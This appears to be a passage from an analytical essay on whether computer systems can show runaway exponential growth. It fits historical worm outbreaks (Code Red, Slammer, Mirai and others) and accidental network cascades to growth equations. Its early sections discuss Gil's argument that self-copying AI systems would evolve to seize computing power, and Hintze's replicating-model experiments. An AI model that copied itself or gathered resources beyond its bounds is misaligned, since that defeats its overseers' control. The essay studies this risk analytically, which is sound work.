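A defender of the distinction could answer that people have children, so a virus's supply of hosts renews itself, whereas computers don't produce computers. That difference matters over decades, but hardly at all over the few weeks of an influenza wave, because the virus spreads through people who are already alive. The supply of computers also grows, though because people keep building them and not because of anything a worm does.

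The argument shows only that growth has a ceiling. For a program that spreads from machine to machine, the limit K in the logistic equation cannot exceed the number of machines that people have installed and switched on. Making thousands of copies on one computer doesn't raise the ceiling, since they all share the same processor. But a program that starts on one machine and can run on a billion others can double about thirty times before reaching the ceiling, many more than the fourth test for runaway growth requires.

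Dependence on people also limits how long a program can last. The investor Elad Gil, who takes the long-term danger from AI seriously, agrees. He writes on his blog that until robots can do the physical work, an AI would be finished if most humans died, and that in the worst case people could shut down every computer in the world. So Fix has a reasonable argument, at least for now, against the idea that programs could outlive humanity, but a much weaker one against an outbreak that harms people while it lasts. For example, a program that shut down the electricity supply would soon stop running, but it would still leave people without power.

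### Whether digital replicators evolve

Computers also copy more accurately than organisms do. A bacterium makes occasional mistakes when it copies its DNA, and a few of those mistakes help its descendants survive an antibiotic. A computer normally copies a file without error, so the thousandth copy of a program is no better at surviving than the first.

Evolution needs replication, heritable variation, and differences in how well the variants reproduce. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011), in *Darwin Inside the Machines*, found that malicious software lacked useful variation. Some viruses changed their appearance from copy to copy to avoid recognition, but their behaviour stayed the same. Random changes to the machine code that ordinary PCs run are of little use, because only a fraction of one per cent are harmless. In artificial-life systems with languages that tolerate mutation, perhaps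 one change in ten or more leaves a working program.

Accidents have occasionally produced variants of computer viruses that survived. Iliopoulos and colleagues mention a copy of the CIH virus that escaped most scanners after it was corrupted in a harmless place, and a fault in Microsoft Word that generated thousands of variants of viruses hidden in documents. They knew of no malware that evolved new behaviour by itself, but they thought somebody could build it. In one experiment they cite, bacteria took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate, and they say computer viruses could go through that many generations in weeks.

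That would require a generation time of a minute or so, and copies would have to be continually removed and replaced. A program that doubles in each generation fills a billion machines in about thirty generations. After that, it can keep evolving only if owners keep cleaning machines and the program keeps reinfecting them. A fast outbreak therefore leaves very little time for evolution, much less than a slow infection that people never quite eliminate.

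Gil argues that once AI systems write their own code and copy themselves, natural selection will favour "greedy" ones that seize more computing power and energy, because they will leave more descendants. He expects this to happen faster than in biology, since software doesn't have to wait for atoms to move. The logic is sound if the copies differ in ways that they pass on.

Hintze's experiments support part of this. He gave 100 small models a fixed budget of computing power, starting with a deliberately poor replicator whose copies were exact only 5.5 per cent of the time. After 16 generations, 92 per cent of copies were exact, because two mutations had spread through the whole population. In another experiment, each genome carried the rules for playing a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. Hintze had the model vary those rules from one copy to the next and selected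 the best players. The line reached a perfect score in 107 steps. Parts of the genome that he did not select for gradually decayed.

The results were very different when models passed on their parameters directly, with random changes. Across 400 populations, the average score on the game rose from 50 per cent to no more than 60. With the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as damage accumulated. In twelve of the others, an error disabled the line of code that caused mutations. The models with this error replaced the rest because none of their offspring had harmful mutations. From then on, every copy was exact, so evolution stopped.

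Natural selection usually favours accurate copying, but organisms never copy themselves perfectly. Programs can, and a program that does so produces no further variation for selection to act on. Gil's prediction therefore depends on some other source of variation. Hintze suggests that a model could copy its parameters and then train the copy on new material, though he did not test this.

Exponential growth doesn't require evolution, since the neutrons in a nuclear bomb multiply exponentially without adapting. But growth is easier to stop when every copy behaves the same way, because a defence that works against one copy works against all of them. In practice, people have supplied the variation by writing new programs. As far as Iliopoulos and colleagues knew, human programmers had designed all of the more than 700,000 malicious programs that appeared in 2007. A worm that used AI to choose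 a new attack for each target could vary its behaviour without evolving.

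## Computer worm outbreaks and how fast they grew

Laboratory experiments show that computers can produce exponential growth, but Casado's claim, read as a historical one, is about what has happened on real networks.

Halstead and Righetti (2026) report in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that individual hackers regularly launched worms between 1998 and 2005, infecting anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems. The outbreaks useful for testing the claim are those where researchers recorded how the number of infected hosts changed over time, not just the total. The records of Code Red in 2001 and Slammer in 2003 are detailed enough to settle whether computer systems can show runaway exponential growth.

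### How a scanning worm grows

Both worms found new hosts by scanning, which means picking internet addresses at random and trying to infect whatever is there. The addresses were 32-bit numbers, so there were 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, to pick from. Most scans reached either no computer or one that the worm could not infect.

Suppose an infected host makes s scans per second, and N hosts on the whole internet are vulnerable. Each scan then has a probability of N/2^32 of finding a vulnerable host, so the number that one copy finds per second is:

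K = s × N / 2^32

This formula appears, with a different letter for K, in the work of Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*. The growth model itself is slightly older. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, defined K as the rate at which one infected host can find and infect others at the start of an outbreak, when nearly all the vulnerable hosts are still clean. They derived the rest as follows:

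1. Let a be the share of vulnerable hosts that the worm has already infected. The number of infected hosts is N × a.
2. Each infected host finds K vulnerable hosts per unit of time, but a share a of those already have the worm. It therefore infects only K(1 − a) new ones.
3. In a short time dt, all the infected hosts together add N × da = N × a × K(1 − a) × dt.
4. Dividing both sides by N and by dt gives the growth equation:

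da/dt = K a(1 − a)

This is the logistic equation that describes bacteria running out of food, but K now stands for the growth rate and not for the ceiling. The ceiling is a = 1, when the worm has infected every vulnerable host. The solution is:

a(t) = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

Here T is the time when the worm has infected half of the vulnerable hosts. Well before T, growth is almost exactly exponential, with a doubling time of about 0.69/K.

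The formula for K implies that a worm spreads through a larger vulnerable population sooner than a smaller one, because each scan is more likely to find a vulnerable host. A worm that makes 4,000 scans per second and starts from one host needs about 161 seconds to reach half of 75,000 vulnerable hosts. With 150,000 vulnerable hosts, it needs about 85 seconds to reach half.

Staniford and colleagues assumed that all infected hosts scan equally fast, that the number of vulnerable hosts stays fixed, and that nobody repairs or disconnects an infected machine. None of these assumptions is quite true of a real outbreak. But when they simulated a worm with ten scans per second and 300,000 vulnerable hosts, the growth rate K that fitted the curve was 2.6 per hour, close to the 2.5 given by the formula.

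The equation also leaves out chance, which matters a good deal while there are only a few copies, because later growth multiplies the lead of a worm that finds several vulnerable hosts early. *Internet Quarantine* reports 100 simulations of a worm like Code Red. After four hours the worm had infected 55 per cent of vulnerable hosts on average, but 80 per cent or more in the fastest few runs.

### The Morris worm

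Robert Morris released the first worm to cause widespread havoc on the internet at 18:00 on 2 November 1988. At 00:34 the next morning, Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted a warning that there might be "a virus loose on the Internet". *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, gives these times and describes computers across the United States slowing to a halt as hidden tasks used up their resources.

The hidden tasks were extra copies of the worm. According to the federal appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction in 1991, the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy before installing itself. Morris expected that administrators might protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the worm install itself anyway every seventh time it got that response. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer, and infected machines accumulated copies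 until they slowed down or crashed.

The error increased the number of copies of the worm but not the number of infected hosts, and the two can grow at very different rates. The extra copies made the worm easier to notice.

The worm infected several thousand hosts, according to *Internet Quarantine*. If it had reached 4,000 when Sudduth wrote his message, it had been doubling about every half hour on average. But the accounts don't record how many hosts it had reached by then, or whether it doubled at a steady pace. The random-scanning formula doesn't apply, because Internet addresses in use were so sparse in 1988 that the worm took its targets from information stored on the machines it had infected. The Morris worm was certainly a replicator, and it probably grew exponentially for a while, but the record isn't good enough to refute the historical reading.

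### Code Red

Code Red infected computers running Microsoft's web-server software. Its two versions appeared a week apart, and comparing them is close to a controlled experiment.

The first version of the Code Red worm, which appeared on 12 July 2001, contained a programming mistake. Each copy was supposed to scan random addresses, but all the copies started their random-number generators from the same fixed values and so worked through the same lists in the same order. Newly infected machines spent their time on addresses that earlier copies had already tried, so more copies did not find more victims. Staniford and colleagues say the spread was linear and never reached many machines.

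Copies of the first version of the Code Red worm could make further copies, but they all searched the same list of addresses, so the worm did not grow in proportion to the number of copies. On 19 July 2001, a second version began to spread. It was almost the same program, but each copy searched a different list. It infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, adding more than 2,000 a minute at its peak.

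Moore and colleagues tracked the outbreak by monitoring a block of addresses that made up one 256th of the internet's address space and contained no vulnerable computers. There was little reason to contact these addresses, so a computer that tried at least twice was probably scanning at random, and they counted it as infected. They found that infections grew exponentially from 11:00 UTC, and that the logistic equation fitted the counts reasonably well with 360,000 vulnerable hosts and a K of 1.6 per hour.

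On the fitted curve, the worm grew from about 120 hosts at 11:00 to about 30,000 at 14:30. That is eight doublings at a nearly steady pace, after which the worm still had fewer than a tenth of the hosts it could infect. The equation can also be checked without relying on the early counts. Under the equation, new infections should peak when half the vulnerable hosts have the worm, at a rate of K × N/4, or 2,400 a minute. The measured peak was a little over 2,000.

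The historical reading is therefore false. Runaway growth can stop and still have happened, as with the chain reaction in a bomb. This answers a defender who objects that 19 July was a single day and that the worm ran out of web servers by the evening. Staniford and colleagues agree that the worm was close to saturation when it stopped, as programmed, at midnight.

### Why the published rates for Code Red differ

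Published doubling times and growth rates for Code Red don't agree. Some of the disagreement is real, and some probably comes from an arithmetic error. The table converts the three fitted values of K. The third column is 1/K, the average time an infected host took to infect its first new host, which is also the time in which the number of infected hosts grew by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

| Outbreak and source | K per hour | 1/K | Doubling time |
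|---|---|---|---|
| July, Staniford and colleagues | 1.8 | 33 minutes | 23 minutes |
| July, Moore and colleagues | 1.6 | 37.5 minutes | 26 minutes |
| August, Staniford and colleagues | 0.7 | 86 minutes | 59 minutes |

The two July figures differ because the researchers measured different things. Staniford and colleagues used the number of scans per hour reaching one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service, while Moore and colleagues counted the computers sending scans. An infected computer may take a while to scan any particular network, so a count of computers can lag behind the outbreak. The doubling times differ by three minutes, which is small for such different methods.

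*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives a third figure for Code Red, a doubling time of 37 minutes. That is much longer than either July measurement, but it is almost exactly 1/K for a K of 1.6 per hour. Most likely somebody mistook the time to grow by a factor of 2.7 for the doubling time. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides by Weaver, Staniford and colleagues, gives about 40 minutes, which may be the same number rounded.

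The sources also give different scanning rates. Moore and colleagues observed about 11 probes per second from each infected machine. At that rate, with 360,000 vulnerable hosts, the formula gives a doubling time of 12 or 13 minutes, about half the measured time. The slides give about six scans per second, which yields 23 minutes, close to the measured time. A computer that gets no answer usually repeats its request, so two probes may often have been one scan. That would reconcile the figures, though neither source offers this explanation.

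K wasn't really constant either. In *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, Zou, Gong and Towsley argue that a model has to include the countermeasures people took during the outbreak and the congestion the worm caused, both of which slowed its spread. A single fitted value of K averages over these changes.

The slower August figure describes a second outbreak. The worm was programmed to start spreading again on the first of the month, and computers with wrong clocks had kept it alive until then. Staniford and colleagues infer from the drop in K that people had repaired more than half of the vulnerable machines in the 11 days between the outbreaks. But Moore and colleagues, who tested 10,000 of the originally infected computers every day, found that only about a third had been repaired when the worm returned. The worm still reached about 275,000 addresses in a day, roughly three-quarters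 of the July total. Based on those figures, repairs alone would have lowered K from 1.8 to between 1.2 and 1.4, but it fell to 0.7. Some internet providers blocked the worm's traffic, which may explain part of the remaining drop.

Counting addresses over longer periods can overstate the number of infected machines, because many providers give a customer's computer a new address each time it connects. Moore and colleagues saw two million infected addresses between 2 and 16 August, but never more than 143,000 in any ten-minute period. The July total is less affected because it covers less than a day.

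Two more worms followed that year. Code Red II, an unrelated program despite its name, concentrated on addresses close to the infected machine, where similar machines were more likely to be. Nimda spread in at least five ways, including email, and its attempts on the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory rose from almost none to nearly 100 per second within half an hour. Both worms spread fast, but a clean growth rate is hard to calculate for either. The equation assumes that a worm chooses its targets evenly across the internet, which neither did, and Code Red II also competed with Code Red for the same machines.

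### Slammer

In 2002 Staniford and colleagues warned that much faster worms were possible. In their simulation, a worm that scanned quickly, divided up the search and started with a prepared list of targets infected nearly every vulnerable host in about 15 minutes. The Slammer worm, which began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, showed that such speed was possible in practice.

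Slammer, also called Sapphire, infected computers running certain Microsoft database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected hosts doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable hosts. Like Code Red, it scanned for targets at random and had no prepared list.

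Slammer spread faster than Code Red because it did not wait for replies. A copy of Code Red requested a connection to a computer and waited for an answer, which most addresses never sent. It could make many attempts at once, but each one spent most of its time waiting. Slammer fit into a single packet, the unit in which computers send data over the internet, and a copy could send itself out repeatedly, limited only by the capacity of the host's internet connection. The average copy made about 4,000 scans per second early in the outbreak, and the fastest that Moore and colleagues observed made 26,000.

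The number of infected addresses they recorded in the first half hour was 74,856. Putting 75,000 vulnerable hosts and 4,000 scans per second into the formula gives:

K = 4,000 × 75,000 / 2^32 ≈ 0.07 per second

The predicted doubling time is 0.69/0.07, or about 10 seconds. This is close to the measured 8.5 seconds, considering that the formula uses only the worm's scan rate and the number of computers it can infect.

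The host count is a minimum, which could explain most of the remaining gap. Because of mistakes in Slammer's random-number generator, each copy scanned only part of the internet, and many never touched the addresses that the researchers were monitoring. If there were about 88,000 vulnerable hosts, the formula would give the measured 8.5 seconds. With 78,000, it would give 9.5 seconds, the slow end of the measurement error.

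Moore and colleagues also give an "initial compromise rate" of seven per minute. Using that number as K in the equation gives a doubling time of about six seconds. The rate agrees with the doubling time of 8.5 seconds only if it means seven doublings per minute, which makes K about 4.9 per minute, or 0.08 per second. Like the 37 minutes for Code Red, the discrepancy seems to come from confusing growth by a factor of 2 with growth by a factor of e.

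Growing from one host to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, or 2.3 minutes at 8.5 seconds per doubling. The outbreak took longer than that.

Running out of hosts would have slowed the worm very little. Under the logistic equation, which allows for this effect, the worm would have half of the vulnerable hosts at 2.3 minutes instead of all of them, and it would reach 90 per cent less than half a minute later.

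The main reason was limited bandwidth, the amount of data that a connection can carry per second. At 4,000 scans per second each, 75,000 copies would have sent 300 million scans per second, but the measured total stopped rising at a little over 55 million after about three minutes. Infected machines at one site often shared a single link to the internet, and once that link was full, another copy behind it did not increase the total. Some networks collapsed under the load. Weaver and colleagues found that the worm followed the simple model for roughly the first 40 seconds, and that local links began to fill up in less than a minute.

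This changed the kind of growth as well as its speed. When the total scanning rate is fixed, new copies no longer speed up the search, and the worm finds new hosts more slowly as fewer remain. Perfectly random scanning at 55 million scans per second would reach 90 per cent of all addresses in about three minutes. Moore and colleagues allow a little over ten minutes for this and don't explain the difference. Perhaps the more congested parts of the internet received far fewer scans than average. The ten minutes are an upper limit. Slammer infected most of its victims in the first few minutes, but the monitoring wasn't precise enough to show exactly when.

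Casado is right that computer systems run into physical limits, but the limit slowed Slammer only after most of its doublings had happened. The worm levelled off at 55 million scans per second, which is what nearly 14,000 copies would produce at the early average rate. A single copy needs almost fourteen doublings to become 14,000.

Within an hour, many network operators had started to block Slammer's traffic, which was easy to recognise. This relieved the congestion, but even the earliest filters came long after the worm had infected almost every host it could.

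Moore and colleagues also concluded that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect 20,000 hosts in under an hour. Before Slammer, experts did not think that software running on 20,000 machines or fewer was a promising target for a scanning worm, because a random scan would rarely find one of them. The number of computers a worm needs to spread exponentially depends on how fast it can search.

### Mirai

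*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) reconstructs the spread of a worm that infected routers, cameras, video recorders and other household devices from August 2016. Mirai tried a short list of manufacturers' default passwords, which many of these devices still used. The infected devices formed a botnet, a network of hijacked machines controlled remotely. Mirai had infected nearly 65,000 devices after 20 hours. The botnet later held steady at between 200,000 and 300,000 devices, and peaked at about 600,000.

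The paper gives Mirai an early doubling time of 75 minutes. There are sixteen such periods in 20 hours, and sixteen doublings from one device make 65,536, so the figure may be an average calculated from the total rather than a steady rate that anyone observed. Mirai is strong evidence that a worm can still build up a huge population long after Code Red, but Code Red and Slammer are better evidence about the shape of the growth curve.

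Mirai was also unusual in that infected devices did only part of the copying. Each one searched for other devices and reported those it could log in to, and a server belonging to the operators then installed the program on them. Mirai was still a replicator, because each infected device led to further infections that did the same. But unlike Slammer, whose copies needed nothing from their author once they were running, Mirai depended on a central server. The server's capacity could limit Mirai's growth, and losing the server could stop it.

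### Shai-Hulud

The Shai-Hulud worm, discovered in September 2025, spread through npm rather than by scanning addresses. Npm is the public registry from which programmers download packages of JavaScript code to build into their own software. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm looked for the developer's login credentials. If these allowed it to publish on npm, it added itself to other packages the developer maintained and released them as new versions, which other developers then installed.

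The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported on 23 September 2025 that a self-replicating worm had compromised more than 500 packages. That total doesn't show how fast the worm spread. K would depend on how often people install or update an infected package, how many of those people have publishing rights, and how many packages each of them maintains. Many companies' build systems install updates automatically, so the worm often didn't have to wait for a person to act. Unlike Slammer, though, it still had to wait for an installation.

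A second version of the worm appeared in November 2025. The security company Wiz reported more than 25,000 affected repositories, or online project folders, belonging to about 350 users on the code-hosting site GitHub, with about 1,000 more appearing every half hour. A steady 1,000 every half hour is linear growth, not exponential. The repositories contained data that the worm had stolen, and one victim's account could produce many of them, so their number reflects the extent of the leak and is a poor guide to how many copies of the worm there were or how fast they were multiplying.

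### The outbreaks compared

The doubling times for Code Red come from the fitted values of K, and the others are as the sources give them.

| Outbreak | Doubling time | Hosts reached | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | unknown | several thousand | *Internet Quarantine* |
| Code Red, July 2001 | 23 to 26 minutes | 359,000 in under 14 hours | Staniford and colleagues; Moore and colleagues |
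| Code Red, August 2001 | 59 minutes | about 275,000 addresses in a day | Staniford and colleagues; Moore and colleagues |
| Slammer, 2003 | 8.5 seconds | at least 75,000, most of them within ten minutes | Moore and colleagues |
| Mirai, 2016 | 75 minutes | 65,000 in 20 hours, about 600,000 at its peak | Antonakakis and colleagues |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | unknown | more than 500 packages | CISA |

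All five worms pass the replication test, one of the four tests for runaway growth, because their copies could produce further copies. Showing that R was above 1 is a little harder, because the equation for scanning worms doesn't include R and assumes that an infected host scans forever. In practice, a host stops when someone cleans it, disconnects it or blocks its traffic, so R at the start of an outbreak is K multiplied by the average time a copy stays active. Few of the machines infected with Code Red stopped before midnight, when the worm itself was set to stop. At 1.6 new victims per hour, a copy that stays active for ten hours has an R of 16. For Slammer, a copy that runs for an hour before somebody blocks it has an R of nearly 300. These values apply only while almost all the vulnerable hosts are still uninfected, which is when R determines whether an outbreak takes off. The other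 three worms each reached hundreds or thousands of victims from a small start, so their R must also have been above 1, but by an unknown amount.

The same calculation shows how quickly defenders would have had to act. To bring R below 1, they had to stop the average copy within 1/K. For Code Red that was a little over half an hour, but *Internet Quarantine* concludes that administrators at the time could not routinely intervene in less than a day. For Slammer it was about 12 seconds, which is too fast for any human response. The Morris worm was well under way before the first public warning, though without a growth curve it is hard to say how much an earlier warning would have helped. Mirai grew more slowly than Code Red, but it infected household devices that nobody was watching. Shai-Hulud is the most doubtful example of a worm spreading too fast for defenders to stop, because one company,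 GitHub, runs the npm registry and can delete infected packages for everyone at once.

Code Red's spread from a single host amounted to about 18 doublings, Mirai's to about 19, and Slammer's to 16, which was enough for a worldwide outbreak. The Morris worm's several thousand hosts amount to about 12 doublings, and Shai-Hulud's 500 packages to nine. An ideal fission bomb needs about 80, but it starts from a single nucleus, whereas a worm starts with a whole computer.

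## Runaway failures that nobody intended

A defender of Casado's claim could accept every measurement of Code Red and Slammer but object that worms don't count. People write worms to spread, so an outbreak may only show what its author intended. On this view, computer systems don't show runaway growth on their own.

By the same reasoning, fission bombs wouldn't count either, since uranium ore doesn't explode and physicists had to work hard to design a bomb that would. The objection works better against the comparison with germs, because nobody designed influenza. It would also help Casado's case for regulating uses, because if software ran away only when somebody wanted it to, laws against those people might be enough. But several networks have run away when nobody wanted them to. In some, the machines kept copying a message, and in others a feedback loop caused the damage without anything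 copying itself.

### The ARPANET in 1980

On 27 October 1980, the ARPANET, the research network that grew into the internet, was unusable for several hours. *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (Rosen, 1981) traced the failure to three versions of a single message.

Small computers called IMPs carried the network's traffic. At least once a minute, each IMP sent its neighbours a routing update, a short report on the state of its lines. The neighbours passed it on to theirs, and it normally reached every IMP in about a tenth of a second. Each update had a number from 0 to 63 to keep old updates from circulating. An IMP passed on an update only if it was later than the last one it had accepted from the same source.

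The numbers started again at 0 after 63, so the engineers needed a special definition of "later". An update counted as later than another if its number was higher by no more than 32, or lower by more than 32. Number 2 was therefore later than number 60. Rosen's most likely explanation of what went wrong is as follows:

1. IMP 50, which had a hardware fault, issued an update numbered 44, or 101100 in binary.
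2. A faulty IMP, either number 50 or its neighbour, number 29, dropped a bit while re-sending the update, which turned 44 into 40 (101000).
3. It dropped another bit, which turned 40 into 8 (001000).
4. Under the definition, 44 was later than 40, 40 was later than 8, and 8 was later than 44.

Every IMP that had accepted number 8 then accepted 40, then 44, then 8 again, and sent each update to all its neighbours. The IMPs used most of their memory and processor time on these three updates. They could no longer exchange the messages that tested their lines, so they marked the lines as dead.

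The copies kept circulating even though their source, IMP 50, was off the network during the outage. Restarting a single IMP didn't help, because its neighbours sent it the bad updates again. Within an hour, the engineers worked out that they could fix the problem by instructing every IMP to ignore updates from IMP 50. Delivering the instruction took several more hours, because most IMPs had no staff nearby and the engineers could reach them only through the jammed network.

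The updates were replicators, because each copy caused an IMP to make more copies. Rosen gives no growth rate, but the growth was probably exponential at first, because an IMP sent each update it accepted out on every line. This growth can't have lasted long, since a message could cross the network in a tenth of a second. The IMPs were then full until the engineers intervened.

### The worm at Xerox PARC

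At about the same time, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) were experimenting with worms that did useful work. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes worms that borrowed idle computers to draw animations or test the network. Each worm had a set number of segments, one per machine. If a segment disappeared, the others found an idle machine and copied the program to it.

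One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and in the morning they found that dozens of computers had crashed. When they restarted one, it ran briefly before the worm took it over and crashed it again. Some of the machines that might still have been running the worm were in locked rooms, but Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency stop, a special packet that made every segment of the worm quit. This stopped the worm, but 100 crashed machines remained around the building.

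The researchers suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted, so that it crashed each new machine before it could join the worm. Because the worm was still missing a segment, the surviving segments kept looking for another machine. If that is right, the growth wasn't exponential, because the corrupted copies didn't copy themselves. The number of crashed machines rose only as fast as a few surviving segments could find idle ones, until hardly any were left.

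Shoch and Hupp also found a way that worms could multiply. If a cable failed between the two halves of a two-segment worm, each half lost contact with the other and started a replacement for it. When the cable worked again, there were two complete worms. Repeated breaks could keep doubling the number, but the timing would depend on when cables failed, not on how many worms there were.

The programmers who wrote these worms had set a limit on the number of copies, and the limit failed, as Robert Morris's did in 1988 when his worm reinfected machines far more often than he expected. A sceptic might still not accept the worms as accidents, because they were meant to copy themselves.

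### Broadcast storms

A badly connected cable can cause a broadcast storm, even without a program that copies itself. In an Ethernet network, the kind found in most offices, devices called switches pass data between computers in units called frames. Some frames are broadcasts, meant for every computer on the network. When a switch receives a broadcast, it sends a copy out through every port except the one it came in by. Ethernet doesn't limit how many times a frame can be passed on, so if the cables form a loop, copies can circulate indefinitely.

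The wiring determines the multiplication factor, R. In a ring of three switches, each copy arriving at a switch leaves on one link to another switch, so R is 1. Every broadcast leaves two copies circling forever, one in each direction, and the total rises only when a computer sends a new broadcast. With four switches, each connected to all the others, every arriving copy leaves on two links, so R is 2 and growth is exponential. If each step takes 10 microseconds and each link carries a gigabit per second, a single small frame can fill all the links in about eight doublings, or less than a tenth of a millisecond.

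The ring also fills up quickly. At the same speeds, a copy crosses each link about 33,000 times a second, and each link can carry about 1.5 million of the smallest frames a second. About 45 broadcasts are therefore enough to fill it, and ordinary computers send broadcasts routinely. Linear growth can be almost as disruptive as exponential growth when capacity is this limited.

Unplugging one cable in the ring ends the storm immediately, because the copies reach the end of the line and stop. Most networks prevent storms with the spanning tree protocol, which Radia Perlman designed in 1985. Switches use it to find loops and shut off the extra links. A storm also stays within one local network, because the routers that connect it to the rest of the internet don't normally forward broadcasts.

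### Congestion collapse

In October 1986, the early internet had the first of a series of congestion collapses, a failure its engineers had worried about. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) reports that data flow between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40.

A computer that sends a packet waits for the receiver to acknowledge it and sends the packet again if no acknowledgement comes. On a busy network, the acknowledgement may be late rather than lost. The sender then resends a packet that is already on its way, which makes the network busier, delays more acknowledgements and causes more senders to resend packets. The standard way of setting the waiting time worked only while the network was at most 30 per cent full.

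Jacobson modelled this with an equation for the length of the queue in each interval, which is about as long as a packet and its acknowledgement take to make a round trip:

L(i) = A + γ × L(i − 1)

Here L(i) is the average queue in interval i, A is the effect of newly arriving traffic, and γ measures how much of the last interval's load carries over, including the repeats it causes. If γ is 0.5, the queue settles at twice A. If γ is above 1, the queue grows exponentially, as a chain reaction does when R is above 1. When γ is 1.2, the queue doubles about every four round trips.

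But the queue soon runs out of room. In one of Jacobson's tests, four pairs of computers shared a link that could hold 50 packets. A queue that started with one packet would reach that limit in fewer than six doublings. Once the link was full, it dropped packets, and the senders repeated those too. Of the 11,000 packets they sent, 4,000 were repeats. Unnecessary repeats used about a quarter of the link's capacity.

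Jacobson's remedy included better waiting times and a limit on how many packets a sender could have in transit. The sender halved the limit when a packet went missing and otherwise raised it by one packet per round trip. If the congestion continued, repeated halving reduced the traffic exponentially, which was necessary because the queues were growing exponentially. With this method, only 89 of 8,281 packets in the test were repeats.

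A new connection starts with a limit of one packet and doubles that limit every round trip until it nears the network's capacity. Jacobson called this exponential growth "slow-start". ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet* describes his solution as still in use, so controlled exponential growth is routine in the networks Casado specialised in.

Congestion collapse is a feedback loop that fails the replication test, because a repeated packet doesn't cause its own copies. The sender makes them because the whole network is slow, possibly as a result of another user's traffic. If all the senders pause briefly, the queues empty and the loop ends. On the ARPANET, by contrast, one IMP that still held the bad updates could have restarted the whole failure. A replicator can also take over a machine that had no part in the original trouble, whereas a feedback loop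 affects only systems that share the overloaded part.

### Retry storms

Modern online services are prone to a similar loop. A program that gets no answer from a server usually tries again, and when many programs do this at once, they can keep the server overloaded. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for a failure that continues after its original cause has gone because some effect of the overload sustains it.

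*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can handle 300 requests per second. Its operators add a cache, which stores recent answers and handles nine requests in ten, so the service can handle 3,000. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle. Operators accept this risk because the arrangement is cheaper and works well nearly all the time.

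Retries can produce exponential growth, but usually not for long. Suppose a service has three layers, and each makes up to four attempts at every request it sends to the layer below. One request at the top can become 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, at the bottom. The load multiplies at each layer and stops growing after the last one. If each failed request leads to only one new attempt at a time, γ in Jacobson's equation is 1 and the backlog grows linearly, by the number of new requests that arrive.

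Huang and colleagues found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations in hundreds of public incident reports, although some reports were too vague for them to be certain. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. The failures most often lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. In over 55 per cent of cases, engineers recovered by reducing the load directly, for example by refusing some requests. Brooker (2021) thinks Bronson and colleagues overstate how new the idea is, because people in control engineering and health care have long known about such problems. That seems fair, as Jacobson had described a very similar loop 33 years earlier. It is still difficult to predict where such a loop will form. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing so with a combination of mathematical models, simulations and imitation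 services.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and software, had 15 major outages in the decade that Huang and colleagues studied, and at least four were metastable failures. Its outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 fits that pattern. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives the sequence of events in Pacific time.

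At 11:48 pm, two automatic processes that update internet addresses interfered with each other and erased the addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other services in Amazon's Northern Virginia region depend on. One of those services keeps a lease on each physical server and must renew it by checking the server every few minutes. The checks needed DynamoDB, so they failed and the leases began to expire.

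Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 am, but the leasing service didn't recover. It had so many leases to re-establish that its attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 am they began limiting new work and restarting some of the service's machines, which cleared the queues. The service had re-established all the leases by 5:28 am, three hours after the original fault was fixed.

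Another loop formed later that morning. An automatic system checks whether servers are healthy and takes them out of use if they aren't. New servers were entering service before their network settings arrived, so healthy servers alternately failed and passed the check. The extra work slowed the checking system, and the delays caused it to take even more capacity out of use. Engineers ended the loop at 9:36 am by turning off the automatic removal.

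AWS doesn't say how long the queues were, so outsiders can't tell whether either loop grew exponentially. The leasing service's backlog probably didn't, because each expired attempt seems to have led to only one new attempt for the same server. If so, the backlog could not exceed the number of servers waiting. The health-check loop was also limited, because it could remove only existing capacity.

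The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* reports that the outage lasted 15 hours and that thousands of sites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat, crashed or ran badly. But they failed because they relied on Amazon's computers, and phones that couldn't load Snapchat didn't spread the fault to other phones. Servers already running in Northern Virginia stayed healthy.

### Why accidents stall

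These cases show that runaway growth in computer systems can happen without anyone intending it. The ARPANET updates and broadcast frames are the best evidence, because in both cases machines multiplied messages that nobody had designed to grow out of control. Both grew so quickly that they filled the network before anyone could intervene.

These failures don't show that an accident could spread like Slammer, which infected tens of thousands of other people's computers and used them to infect more. A routing update could multiply only on machines that ran the ARPANET's software, and a retry goes back to the service that is already overloaded. This left little room for growth, so these failures generally don't meet the fourth test for runaway growth, which requires many doublings. They jammed the systems they needed in order to continue, which stalled the network or service.

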